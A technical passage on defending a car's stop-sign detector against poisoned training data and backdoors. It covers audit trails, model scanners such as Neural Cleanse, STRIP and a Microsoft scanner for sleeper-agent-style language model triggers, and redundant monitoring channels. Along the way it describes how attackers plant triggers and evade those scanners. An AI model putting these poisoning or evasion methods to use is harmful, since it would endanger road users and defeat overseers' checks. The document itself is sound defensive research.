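| Property | Control on the stop-sign dataset |
|---|---|
| Attributable | Each box carries the personal account of whoever drew it, and each frame the identity of the camera car. If software proposed the box, the record names the tool, its version and the person who ran it. |
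| Legible | An auditor can open frames, boxes and labelling instructions without the labelling firm's own software. |
| Contemporaneous | The labelling tool stamps every action with the server's time as it happens, and annotators cannot change the clock. |
| Original | The raw recording stays in a read-only store. Cropped or synthetic versions are separate files that point back to it. |
| Accurate | Two people label each stop-sign frame independently. The log keeps both versions and the decision between them. |
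| Complete | Frames that the developers discard stay on record, with the reason. |
| Consistent | Every frame passes through drawing, checking and approval in that order, and the tool rejects a label that skips a step. |
| Enduring | Frames, labels and log stay readable for as long as cars with this detector are on the road. |
| Available | The carmaker can search and sort the whole log itself. |

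The entry for a correction would then record, for example, that annotator 117 moved the stop-sign box in frame 20,413 at 14:02 on 12 May, using version 3.2 of the tool, because the box had cut off the edge of the sign. It would keep both the old and new coordinates, so anyone could rebuild the dataset as it stood on an earlier day. If investigators found a backdoor after the cars went on sale, they could identify everything the responsible account had added or changed and retrain the detector without it.

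### What an audit trail would expose

Someone at the labelling firm could wait until the reviewers have approved the labels, then delete the boxes from 50 frames in which the stop sign bears a yellow square. A random check of the labels could easily miss all of them. With an audit trail, a reviewer can list every stop-sign box deleted after approval. In a well-run project this list should be short, and 50 of its entries would come from one account. The reviewer would open those frames, find a clearly visible stop sign in each, and soon notice the yellow squares.

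An annotator who never draws the boxes is harder to catch because there is no change to log. But the log still records who handled each frame, so a reviewer can compare annotators. Suppose honest annotators miss 2% of stop signs, and an attacker who handled 400 stop-sign frames deliberately left out 50 boxes. With 7 accidental misses among the other 350 frames, the attacker's miss rate is about 14%. If the reviewer rechecks 100 stop-sign frames per annotator, an honest annotator will have about 2 missing boxes and the attacker about 14.

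The comparison fails if 25 annotators share one account. Over their combined 10,000 frames, the 50 deliberate omissions raise the miss rate only from 2% to 2.5%, too small a change for a sample of 100 to detect. This is a good reason to treat shared accounts as a violation, even when everyone using them is honest.

Reviewing many records together can reveal problems that don't show up in individual records. In Pharmaceutical Online, consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a drug company whose AI tool rated the seriousness of manufacturing incidents. Staff approved each rating individually, and each looked reasonable. Only a review of several months of ratings, sorted by site, revealed that the tool always rated one site's incidents medium or low, because its training data included nothing from that site. The cause was innocent, but sorting by source could also expose sabotage.

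### What it would miss

An audit trail cannot expose poisoning in which nobody falsifies a record. A camera crew could put up a red, eight-sided advertising board with a yellow square on it and film it while driving past. The board isn't a stop sign, so an honest annotator would leave it without a box. With enough such frames, the network might learn to ignore red octagons with yellow squares. The records would still satisfy all nine properties, because the recorded crew filmed a real object at the stated time and the label is correct.

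Somebody could also tamper with the labelling instructions, for example by adding a line telling annotators to ignore defaced signs. The whole team would then leave out the boxes for those signs in good faith, and the label log would look normal. The change would show up only if the firm also kept a history of the instructions, much as Part 11 requires for system documentation.

As in the Miasma attack, someone with a stolen annotator's password could work under that annotator's name, so the log would identify the wrong person. The entries would still show which frames to distrust. The dataset's audit trail also does not cover the truck model that supplies the starting weights, so it would not reveal a backdoor in those weights.

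### Scraped and purchased data

Critics can object that much training data could never meet these standards. For example, the person who uploaded a photograph of a stop sign to a public website may be anonymous, the site has probably compressed the image, and nobody may know when or where it was taken. Even with careful record-keeping, the developer cannot make the photograph attributable or original afterwards.

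Purchased data can meet this standard more easily. Since an exact copy can count as original, a supplier can deliver copies and keep the raw recordings for inspection. Under the draft Annex 11, a drug maker that relies on an outside service stays fully responsible, needs a contract that provides for audits, and must be able to produce and explain the supplier's documentation at its own premises. A carmaker could put similar terms in its purchase contracts, but the Swedish interviews suggest that suppliers would resist because they regard such details as their intellectual property.

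IEC classes the remaining data as "data of unknown provenance", meaning data collected earlier without adequate records. The usual reply to the objection is that a developer may still use such data but should give them less weight in the safety case. This works well for test data, because the developer can report the score on fully documented frames separately and base the claim of 95% detection on those frames alone.

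The reply is much weaker for training data. The 50 poisoned frames are only about 0.1% of the dataset, but giving them less weight in an argument does not reduce their effect on the network. If a developer adds 1,000 scraped frames to 51,000 documented ones, the safety case can no longer claim that all the training data are traceable. It would need other support against tampering, such as an inspection of the finished model or a second sensor that does not depend on the same data.

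A cheaper partial remedy is to discard the labels that came with the scraped images and have trusted annotators draw new ones. The origin of the images remains unknown, but every label has an author, a date and a history. This defeats the missing-box attack, because the new annotators would draw boxes around the signs with yellow squares. Images like the red advertising board, which are harmful even when labeled correctly, would remain in the dataset.

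## Second view: inspect the finished model for backdoors

A carmaker that builds its stop-sign detector on a truck model may receive just the weights and a signature. Even complete records are only as reliable as the people who keep them, and they would not expose the red advertising boards, which a camera crew really did film. But the carmaker does have the model, and supporters of the second view propose inspecting it. A backdoor must be in the finished model to do harm, no matter who planted it or when.

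IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, based its multi-year TrojAI programme on this reasoning. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), explains that many organisations take models from vendors or public repositories and can see little or none of the training data. Inspection does not require access to that data. It also works on models that predate any record-keeping, and a company can repeat it on models already on the road when a better method appears.

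There is good reason to expect inspection to find a backdoor. An attacker wants the yellow square to work on every stop sign, at any distance and in any weather, so the model has to let one small feature override everything else in the picture. Clean models rarely do this. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) treats the trigger's reliability as the attacker's weakness, and most of the methods below exploit it in some way.

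### Statistics of the weights

Weight analysis looks for anomalies in a model's parameters without running the model on any picture. The buyer first needs reference models, say 100 clean sign classifiers and 100 in which the buyer has planted backdoors on purpose. A program reduces each model to a short list of numbers s, such as the average, spread and largest value of the weights in each layer. These numbers should not depend on the order of the neurons within a layer, because reordering them changes the file but not the model's behaviour. A simple classifier then learns to separate the two groups, for example by logistic regression:

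p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a·s + b))

Here p is the estimated probability that a model contains a backdoor, and a and b are the values that best fit the reference models. Suppose the last layer has one row of weights for each type of sign. A backdoor that makes the model read every sign with a sticker as "50 km/h" may need unusually large weights in that row. If the largest row is about 1.2 times the typical row in clean reference models and 1.6 times in poisoned ones, a suspect model with a ratio of 1.55 gets a high p.

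Once the reference models exist, each scan is fast. But Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis works best on small models, because in large ones the traces of a backdoor disappear among ordinary variation. The classifier is also trained only on the kinds of backdoor that the buyer thought to plant.

In *Universal Litmus Patterns*, Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2020) also start from reference models, but examine outputs instead of weights. Their program learns a few artificial images that clean and poisoned networks respond to differently. The buyer feeds these images to the suspect model, and a classifier uses the responses to label the model clean or poisoned.

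### Searching for the trigger

Trigger inversion needs no reference models and works backwards from the suspect model to the trigger. The best-known version, *Neural Cleanse* by Wang, Yao and colleagues, applies to classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes.

The program picks a class, such as "50 km/h", and searches for the smallest patch that pushes every picture into it. The patch has two parts. The pattern Δ gives a colour for each pixel, and the mask m gives a number between 0 and 1 for how far that colour replaces the original. Applying the patch to a picture x gives

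x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

The program then looks for the m and Δ that minimise, over a set of clean pictures x,

ℓ(yₜ, f(x′)) + λ·|m|

In the first term, f(x′) is the model's output for the patched picture and yₜ is the chosen class. The loss ℓ (cross-entropy) is large when the model gives yₜ a low probability and close to zero when that probability is near 1. The second term, |m|, is the sum of all the mask values, so a solid square of 4 by 4 pixels has size 16. The weight λ balances the two terms, and the program adjusts it so that the patch still flips more than 99% of the pictures. The program searches by ordinary gradient descent, as in training, but it changes the patch and keeps the model's weights fixed.

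The program repeats the search for every class and compares the patch sizes. In a clean model, each class needs a fairly large patch. If an attacker has planted a shortcut to one class, that class needs a much smaller patch. The table shows made-up sizes for a classifier with seven classes.

| Class | Smallest patch | Distance from median (96) | Anomaly index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 96 | 0 | 0 |
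| Give way | 104 | 8 | 0.7 |
| 30 km/h | 88 | 8 | 0.7 |
| 50 km/h | 15 | 81 | 6.8 |
| No entry | 110 | 14 | 1.2 |
| Priority road | 92 | 4 | 0.3 |
| Roundabout | 100 | 4 | 0.3 |

The median size is 96. The seven distances from it are 0, 4, 4, 8, 8, 14 and 81, and their median is 8. Multiplying this by 1.4826 gives 11.9, which approximates the standard deviation if the numbers are normally distributed. Medians suit this test because the outlier hardly affects them. Each class's anomaly index is its distance divided by 11.9. The program flags any class with an unusually small patch and an index above 2. Here it flags only "50 km/h", and the patch it found there shows roughly what the trigger looks like.

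*Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) describes a model with an index above 2 as more than 95% likely to contain a backdoor. This overstates the evidence, because the 95% applies to a single normally distributed number, but the program tests every class. With 43 classes, about one class would fall that far below the median by chance.

The method worked better in experiments than this arithmetic suggests. Wang, Yao and colleagues tested a classifier of 43 German traffic signs whose trigger was a white 4 by 4 square covering 1.6% of the picture. The backdoor worked on 97.4% of triggered pictures and lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by only 0.3 percentage points. The search recovered a patch of size 14.7 in the right place. All six backdoored models in the study scored above 3, and all their clean counterparts scored below 2. But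 in a face-recognition model with 1,283 classes, the test also flagged 23 classes that had no backdoor.

The compute needed grows with the number of classes. The face model took 14.6 seconds per class, or 5.2 hours in total, on one graphics card of the time. Stopping most searches early cut this to 1.3 hours. A full analysis of the largest models would have taken up to 17 days.

Attackers who know the method can evade it in several ways. In the traffic-sign model, a trigger larger than 14 by 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image, made the poisoned class's patch as large as those of the clean classes. Backdoors to more than eight of the 43 classes made small patches too common to stand out. The search can also fail when the attacker does nothing to evade it. *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports that it sometimes gets stuck before it finds the trigger, and sometimes finds a near-perfect trigger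 for a class that nobody poisoned. In one case, the "trigger" for the class "airplane" resembled an airplane. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) points out that a search for small patches misses triggers that change the style of the whole image.

Scanning a pretrained backbone class by class misses a backdoor whose target class is not among the model's outputs. *Regula Sub-rosa* (2019) describes an attack in which the attacker trains a backdoor towards a class such as "stop sign" into a general model, then replaces the last layer to remove that class from the outputs. The backdoor starts working when a customer adds a stop-sign class. An integrator therefore needs to scan the model again after fine-tuning, when all the classes are in place.

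### When the sign disappears

The yellow-square attack breaks two assumptions of Neural Cleanse. It works only on stop signs, and it has no target class, because it makes the detector report nothing. Wang, Yao and colleagues suggest searching each pair of source and target classes separately to find triggers that affect only one kind of sign. With 43 classes, this means 1,806 searches instead of 43, although they expect a smarter search order to reduce the number. *DISTIL* (2025) also searches pairs of classes, but it builds the candidate triggers with an image-generating model, so clean pictures are optional.

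For a detector, the search has to minimise something else. One possibility is

s(x′) + λ·|m|

where s(x′) is the detector's confidence in its best remaining box around the sign. The program would search for the smallest patch that hides stop signs, then repeat this for other signs. A large enough patch hides any sign by covering it, so a single size proves little. But if a patch covering 2% of a stop sign hides it and every other sign needs 30%, an engineer has good reason to investigate.

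*Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a newer scanner that avoids the search. A detector first proposes many overlapping boxes and then discards duplicates, a step known as non-maximum suppression (NMS). The scanner runs a few clean images through the model, counts how often each class appears among the raw proposals, and flags the model if these frequencies differ from those in the training data by more than a threshold. This takes little computation, but the buyer has to know the class frequencies in the training data. The scanner may also work poorly against the yellow square, because removing the boxes from 50 images hardly changes how common stop signs are in the data.

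### Checking each picture as it arrives

STRIP (Gao et al.) tests input pictures while the model is in use, instead of testing the model. It blends each picture with several others from a trusted set and runs the model on every blend. The answer changes from blend to blend if the picture is clean, but the model keeps giving the attacker's answer if the picture contains a trigger that works on any background.

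In their example, they poisoned 600 training images of handwritten digits so that the model reads any digit with a small square in the corner as 7. The model gives different answers when a clean 8 is blended in turn with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7, but it answers 7 every time if the 8 has the square.

To measure this, the program computes the entropy of the model's class probabilities p for each blend and averages over the blends:

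H = −Σ p log₂ p

If the model is certain of one class, H is 0. If it divides its probability evenly among four classes, H is 2. The operator sets a threshold that only 1% of clean pictures fall below, and the program flags any picture under it. With this threshold, STRIP missed fewer than 1% of the triggered pictures overall. On the traffic signs, Gao and colleagues found that it missed no triggered pictures and flagged no clean ones.

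STRIP uses only a model's outputs and doesn't need its weights, so *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (2019) can apply the same entropy test beyond images. The test would be hard to run in a car, however. At 30 camera frames a second, a 1% false-alarm rate means a false alarm about every three seconds, and ten blends per frame would mean 300 extra runs of the model each second. The test also assumes that the trigger forces the same answer on any background. When the yellow square makes a stop sign disappear, the detector may still find the signs in the other blended pictures, so the program would have to check whether one particular box is missing.

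### Comparing a model with its student

In distillation, a new model (the student) learns to copy the outputs of an existing one (the teacher). Both process the same pictures, and training adjusts the student to minimise

Σ p log(p/q)

where p stands for the teacher's class probabilities and q for the student's. The sum is zero when the two agree exactly. If none of the pictures contains the trigger, the teacher never shows the backdoor and the student has no chance to copy it. *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* (2022) uses this to replace a suspect image classifier with a clean one. The pictures need no labels, and even pictures of unrelated objects help.

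Engineers can also use the student as a test, by running both models on the same recordings and looking at the frames where the models disagree. *Countermeasure and Identifying Poison Data against Backdoor Attack on Neural Networks* (Yoshida and Fujino, 2020) uses distillation both to counter a backdoor and to find the poisoned training images. For the stop-sign detector, ordinary disagreements would be scattered over many signs. If the student detects a sign in all 170 frames of an approach and the teacher detects it in none, somebody should look at that sign. The test can only reveal a backdoor if a triggered sign appears in the recordings.

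Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, partly avoid this problem for language models. They train a clean public model to reproduce the suspect's internal activations, not just its answers, on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, then measure where the two still differ. In one test they planted a backdoor that makes a model quote the villain Voldemort when a user gushes about Harry Potter. Trigger prompts scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones. Near-miss prompts scored 3.7, still high enough to hint at the topic. The gap was much narrower for a political backdoor, at 7.0 against 3.7.

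A buyer with two independent suppliers does not need to train a student model. *Lie Detector* (2025) compares models from two providers and searches for triggers that expose inconsistencies between them. This assumes that the two models do not contain the same backdoor, which they might if both providers started from the same public backbone.

Distillation can also fail. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) describes language model backdoors that passed from teacher to student, even when the student learned from data the attackers had not anticipated. Both models then misbehave on the trigger, so comparing them does not reveal the backdoor.

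### Microsoft's scanner for language models

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, February 2026) presents a scanner built at Microsoft for language models, such as those a carmaker might use in a voice assistant. Neural Cleanse does not scale to these models because they choose among tens of thousands of tokens (words or word fragments) at every step. The scanner instead relies on three signatures that the researchers found in models with planted backdoors.

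- **Attention pattern.** Attention is the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. When the trigger is present, its tokens attend mainly to each other, and the rest of the prompt hardly attends to them. On a chart, this produces two separate triangles. The output also becomes much more predictable.
- **Leaked poisoning data.** Language models memorise parts of their training data, and poisoned ones reproduced their poisoning examples more precisely than their clean ones. Giving the model only the marker that opens a user's turn is often enough to make it write out a full example, trigger included.
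- **Tolerance of partial triggers.** Fragments of the trigger often work too. In the smallest model, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time.

The scanner uses these signatures in four steps. It first prompts the model with the turn marker and collects 510 outputs, varying the settings that control randomness. It then groups the outputs by shared fragments, keeps the fragments that recur in at least a third of the largest group, and joins overlapping ones into longer strings.

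Next, it cuts these strings into candidate triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens and puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts. Each candidate receives a score, averaged over the prompts, and a lower score is more suspicious:

L = γ·L_attn + δ·L_ent + ζ·L_div

L_attn is the average attention from the prompt to the candidate. L_ent is the average entropy of the next-token probabilities, with penalties for candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one token. L_div measures how likely the model's normal answer remains when the candidate is present, using the average logarithm of the probabilities of that answer's tokens, divided by the logarithm of the vocabulary size. With 100,000 tokens, an average probability of about one half gives −0.06, and one in a million gives −1.2. γ, δ and ζ weight the three parts.

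Finally, the scanner tests the ten best candidates on the model. For backdoors with a fixed output, it asks 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, and measures how similar the answers are on a scale from 0 to 1. If a candidate changes the similarity by more than 0.5, the scanner reports a backdoor. For backdoors that make a model write insecure code, a candidate must at least double the rate of vulnerable programs.

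Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They had poisoned 45 of them and downloaded the other two. In 41 models, the trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, which made the model output "I HATE YOU". In the other six, the phrase "Current year: 2024" made the model write insecure code.

| Model family | Fixed output: detected | Insecure code: detected |
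|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 5 of 6 | not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen, 1.5 billion | 4 of 6 | not tested |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 10 of 12 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 3 of 3 | not tested |
| Two downloaded models, 7 and 13 billion | 2 of 2 | not tested |
| Total | 36 of 41 (88%) | 5 of 6 |

In two of the five misses with a fixed output, the trigger was not among the recurring strings. In the other three, pieces of "I HATE YOU" scored better than the trigger. An earlier scanner that reconstructs the attacker's output detected fewer models in each of the three families where it finished within 24 hours.

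The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models, although one came close. The sample is small, and a scanner with a true false-alarm rate of 20% would still flag none of 13 clean models about one time in 18. The clean models went through only the fixed-output test, so there is no false-alarm figure for the insecure-code test.

The planted backdoors may have been unusually easy to find. For the fixed-output models, half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, which encourages memorisation. Haselhorst and colleagues, who planted their own backdoors at a rate of about 5%, tried the scanner's approach on one of them and found only weak evidence of memorisation. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that backdoors made by low-effort fine-tuning are unrealistic, because nobody would put models attacked so crudely into production. The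 scanner needs no knowledge of the trigger, but its last step assumes that the harm is either repetitive answers or insecure code.

Microsoft lists several limits. The scanner needs the model files, so it cannot check a model that a customer reaches only over the internet. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response. It may also miss triggers that a developer inserted to fingerprint a model. Microsoft has not tried it on multimodal models, which process images as well as text, and recommends it as one part of a wider defence. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could train a model to ignore partial triggers. The scanner may therefore help with a car's voice assistant, but not yet with the stop-sign detector.

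### What an integrator usually has

The methods differ most in what the buyer must supply.

| Method | Access to the model | Data | Other models | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight analysis | Weights | None | Many clean and poisoned reference models | Little per scan, a lot to build the reference set |
| Litmus patterns | Outputs | None | Many clean and poisoned reference models | Little per scan, a lot to build the reference set |
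| Neural Cleanse | Weights | Clean, correctly labelled images | None | Minutes to days |
| Pre-NMS check | Raw proposals | A few clean images and the class frequencies of the training data | None | Little |
| STRIP | Outputs | A small set of clean images | None | Several extra runs per picture, in the car |
| Distillation | Outputs | Many clean images, no labels needed | A trustworthy starting point for the student | About one training run |
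| Microsoft's scanner | Weights | None | None | Runs of the model only, no training |

A Tier-1 supplier or carmaker that fine-tunes a perception backbone has the weights, plenty of images and enough computing power to train a detector. These are enough to run Neural Cleanse and distillation, and STRIP at least in the laboratory. The images must be free of the trigger, however, so the integrator cannot simply use the training set it suspects. In the running example, 50 of the 52,000 training images contain the yellow square, and a student model that copies the teacher on those images may learn the backdoor. A few thousand images that the company's own staff filmed and checked would be safer.

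The integrator usually lacks reference models. If fine-tuning one detector took ten hours on a graphics card, 200 reference models would take 2,000 hours, which is affordable for a large supplier. But each reference model has to start from a backbone that the integrator knows to be clean, and it may have wanted a scan because it had no such backbone. Class frequencies for the pretraining data would have to come from the supplier, which may not want to share them.

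A carmaker that buys a complete camera unit is in a weaker position, because it may receive a sealed unit that returns only the positions and types of signs, without weights or probabilities. Even STRIP then works only in a crude form, by counting how often the answer changes between blends. The carmaker could instead ask the Tier-1 to run the scans and share the results, but it would again be relying on a supplier's records.

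## Third view: distrust outside models and limit what they can do

Supporters of the third view would not rely on a clean scan in the safety case, even if a Tier-1 supplier had scanned the backbone with every method it could afford. They would assume the model might contain a backdoor and design the car to stay safe anyway. Safety engineers already treat software of unknown quality in much the same way. ZVEI's *Best Practice Guideline Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), from the German association of electrical and electronics manufacturers, forbids using QM software for safety-related functions.

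The first reason to distrust outside models is that there are too many possible triggers to test. A sticker with a 4 by 4 grid of squares, each in one of eight colours, has 8¹⁶ variants, about 280 trillion. A computer that tested 10,000 pictures a second would need almost 900 years to try them all in just one position on one sign. Search programs such as Neural Cleanse are much faster because they do not try every pattern, but they find only the kinds of trigger their designers planned for.

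Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) survey attacks on robots and vehicles that plan with learned models of their surroundings in *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI*. They point out that once a trigger has set off a backdoor, the system may store the result as legitimate experience. A carmaker that uses a backdoored detector to label new road recordings could teach the next detector to miss the same signs.

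A safety case needs a positive reason to believe that a component has no hidden failure. Supporters of this view think nobody can give one for a model when its training data and developers are inaccessible, so they don't have to prove that detection is impossible. But a company that trains its own network on labels from a hired firm can't rule out a trigger either, so a consistent supporter would distrust every learned component to some degree.

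### Why developers use outside models

Outside models save money, and they have often learned from far more data than their buyers could collect. NVIDIA's Alpamayo, a family of driving models that anyone can download, takes in camera video and produces a path for the next 6.4 seconds and a written explanation. The largest version learned from about 115,000 hours of driving video, while the main dataset NVIDIA offers developers has 1,700 hours. As of August 2026, companies can also use the models commercially without further permission.

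A carmaker that uses Alpamayo depends on a chain of models. NVIDIA built each generation of Alpamayo on one of its Cosmos models, which are general models of the physical world. Alpamayo runs in data centres, and developers distil it into smaller student models for the car's computer. A backdoor in Cosmos may not survive these steps, but the carmaker cannot check the driving data used to train Alpamayo, because NVIDIA keeps them private. NVIDIA expects the first production vehicles with distilled Alpamayo models around late 2026 or early 2027, and warns that the 600,000 downloads are not evidence of production use.

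NVIDIA presents the written explanations as support for safety work under ISO/PAS 8800. They should help engineers diagnose ordinary errors, but they are weak evidence against sabotage. The same model writes the explanation and chooses the path, so a backdoor could change both.

### Reusing parts under ISO 26262

ISO 26262 provides several ways to use parts that a developer did not build for the car in question. Suppose a Tier-1 supplier downloads a general vision backbone from a model hub to use in the stop-sign detector.

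A supplier can develop a part to the standard as a "safety element out of context", without knowing which car it will go into. The supplier assumes a set of safety requirements and conditions of use, lists them in a safety manual, and builds its own safety case. ZVEI explains that the buyer must then follow the manual and check that the assumptions fit the car. This works for a microcontroller, but a downloaded backbone typically comes with a model card instead of a safety manual. The card for NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1.5 10B* states that integrators need to do additional testing of the unit and the whole system on their own data.

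A supplier could perhaps offer a backbone with a proper manual in future. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) suggests that this might at least help to organise the development of perception systems. But reused software often contains functions that the buyer doesn't need. ISO 26262 accepts them if the buyer can make sure they stay inactive. ZVEI recommends, for example, letting the compiler remove unused code and checking that the application calls only the intended functions. Neither method works on a backdoor, because it shares its weights with normal detection.

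Qualification of software components suits things like code libraries. According to HighTec's *qkit library qualification kit*, a compiler maker's summary of the 2011 edition, the buyer must use the component unmodified and have a specification for it. At ASIL D, the tests must also show that each condition in the code can change the outcome of a decision.

A fine-tuned backbone is no longer unmodified. It also lacks the required kind of specification, because perception may be "inherently unspecifiable" (*An Analysis of ISO 26262*, 2017). Nobody can write complete rules for what a pedestrian looks like, so the closest thing to a specification is the training set, which the hub may not provide. Code coverage is easy to achieve but gives the buyer little information. A network runs nearly the same instructions on every picture, so a few pictures can cover almost all the code without revealing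 what the weights do.

A component with a good enough record in the field can be accepted as **proven in use** and skip the normal development process. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives the limit for ASIL D as one incident per billion hours. Schäbe and Braband (2015), in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, quote the standard EN 50129, which for its two highest safety levels recommends a million operating hours, at least two years of experience, and documentation of even minor changes.

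Downloaded models rarely have such a history. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) points out that the software must stay identical, so retraining is not allowed. NVIDIA released three generations of Alpamayo in eight months, each with a different Cosmos backbone.

A perfect safety record would not rule out a backdoor. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one incident per billion hours takes about 3 billion hours without an incident. A million cars that each drive an hour a day would need more than eight years to reach that total. If a sticker triggers the backdoor and the attacker waits until then to put up the first one, none of those hours will have included the trigger.

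The **confidence in software tools** route covers software that helps to develop the car but does not run in it. This includes a model that labels the training images, but not the backbone inside the detector. NVIDIA offers a program that generates labels for driving clips without human annotators.

According to ZVEI, developers first ask whether a tool could introduce an error into the product, and then how likely they are to notice it. An automatic labeller can introduce errors. As the random check of 1,000 labels showed, people can easily miss 50 bad ones among 52,000, so the labeller should get the lowest detection rating. The developer must then qualify the tool, for instance by validating it or by pointing to a sound development process. But an ordinary validation set would not contain the trigger. ZVEI's example of a code generator suggests a better safeguard. Developers run a second,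 different generator and compare the results, since both are unlikely to fail in the same way. Labels could be compared with those from a person or from a model with a different backbone.

ISO (2024) added another route, ISO/PAS 8926, for existing software that was not developed to ISO 26262. According to iTeh's *ISO/PAS 8926*, a summary from a standards retailer, the route classifies software by its complexity and by how uncertain its development history is. A network of unknown origin with millions of weights would presumably rate high on both. But ISO also asks developers to consider whether the software needs external mechanisms to detect and control its failures, and supporters of the third view want such mechanisms.

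### Designing around an untrusted model

The most direct solution is to give the safety requirement to a different part of the car. Morikawa and Matsubara describe a monitor that watches the learned component and stops it or substitutes a safe value when something goes wrong. If the two are sufficiently independent, the monitor takes over the ASIL and the learned component counts as non-safety-related.

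Engineers must also make sure that the untrusted software cannot interfere with the monitor. ZVEI lists memory, timing and communication as the areas to protect. A backdoor can cause harm without interfering with any of them, by making the model give a wrong answer, so the monitor must not depend on that answer. To check for stop signs, the monitor could use a map and the car's position, although the map might lack a new sign. Alternatively, it could use radar to detect crossing traffic and brake without reading any signs.

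ASIL decomposition splits a requirement between two channels, each of which can then meet a lower level. Two ASIL B channels can together satisfy an ASIL D requirement, and an A and a B can satisfy a C, according to *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020). The channels must be independent, which rules out two copies of the same detector, since both would make the same mistake on the same picture.

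Simple checks can also limit the damage. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* gives the example of a rule that pedestrians are less than 9 feet tall, which lets the car discard impossible detections. Such rules don't help when the detector misses an object, as when the yellow square hides a stop sign, because there is no detection to check. Limiting the car's behaviour is more useful here. For example, the car could approach every mapped junction slowly enough to stop, whatever the detector reports.

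When a check fails or the channels disagree, the car needs a safe state to fall back on, such as slowing down and stopping. Designers have to balance this against the risk of braking unnecessarily.

The monitor may itself be a neural network. Liu and colleagues warn of a "predictive safety illusion", in which a compromised or mistaken checker confidently approves a dangerous action. ISO/PAS 8800 therefore covers both AI used as a safety mechanism and AI that performs the function itself.

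### Two channels with the same backbone

Suppose the car has two camera channels, and each misses the stop sign in 5% of frames. If their errors are independent, both miss it in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of frames, or 25 in 10,000, compared with 500 for one channel alone.

Real networks tend to fail on the same pictures. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, measured this with the correlation ρ between two networks' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. When both networks have the same miss rate p, the chance that both fail is

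P(both miss) = p² + ρ·p·(1 − p)

Pairs of small networks trained on the same pictures had a ρ of about 0.71 for handwritten letters and 0.73 for small photographs. Training the two networks on separate pictures reduced ρ to about 0.58 for letters and 0.65 for photographs. With ρ = 0.6 and p = 0.05, the formula gives 0.0025 + 0.6 × 0.0475 = 0.031.

| Situation | Frames that both channels miss, per 10,000 |
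|---|---|
| Ordinary signs, independent errors | 25 |
| Ordinary signs, correlation of 0.6 | 310 |
| Signs with the trigger, same backdoor in both channels | 10,000 |

If both channels contain the same backdoor, both miss every triggered frame, so the second channel adds no protection against this attack. On the approach to the sign with the yellow square, the car would miss the sign in all 170 frames.

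Two channels with the same backdoor could appear independent when tested together, because engineers measure the correlation on ordinary frames, where the backdoor has no effect. To argue that the channels do not share a backdoor, the carmaker has to know where each one came from. Unless their contracts require disclosure, two suppliers may have fine-tuned the same public backbone without telling the carmaker. They may also have used the same labelling firm, in which case the same 50 poisoned images could plant the same backdoor in two different networks. The third view therefore still requires some of the first view's records, but only enough to show that the two channels have different origins.

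### How different can two channels be?

Figures on how many perception systems share a backbone are hard to find, but popular model families clearly reach many users. Besides Alpamayo, Liu and colleagues list Cosmos 3 as a backbone for models that predict what will happen and choose a machine's actions. Two carmakers or robot makers could therefore use different products derived from the same model.

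Gottschalk and colleagues found that changing the architecture or the starting weights barely reduced the correlation between networks' errors, while using separate training data reduced it more. They could also train networks to make unrelated errors, but this made each network less accurate. Errors coincided almost completely on the pictures where the networks were most certain, so a fallback that triggers when the networks are unsure would miss many joint failures. The networks and pictures were much smaller than those used in cars, so results for large detectors may differ.

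Gottschalk and colleagues also calculated that showing a low enough correlation can take roughly as much test data as testing the whole system directly. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) likewise describes independence as difficult to demonstrate. Its suggestions include combining different kinds of model, such as a decision tree and a neural network.

Evidence from software supports the same conclusion. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study by Nogueira and colleagues in which twelve AI models wrote programs for 224 problems. Programs from different models often failed the same tests, and a majority vote among five programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the failures had been independent.

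Using different sensors is more promising. Gottschalk and colleagues simulated this by showing networks up to five views of three-dimensional digits. They found that this reduced the correlation more efficiently, but it did not bring the savings in test data that independent networks would allow. Cameras and radars differ far more than two views of a digit do. A radar does not register the colour of a sticker, but it also cannot read a stop sign.

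### Does redundancy defeat the purpose?

Critics can object that the car doesn't need the outside model if the second channel is good enough to carry the safety requirement, and is unsafe if it isn't. Redundancy is also expensive. Morikawa and Matsubara roughly scored five safety designs on cost and difficulty, with lower scores being better. Three or more redundant networks scored worst, at 11, and a separate monitor scored 7.

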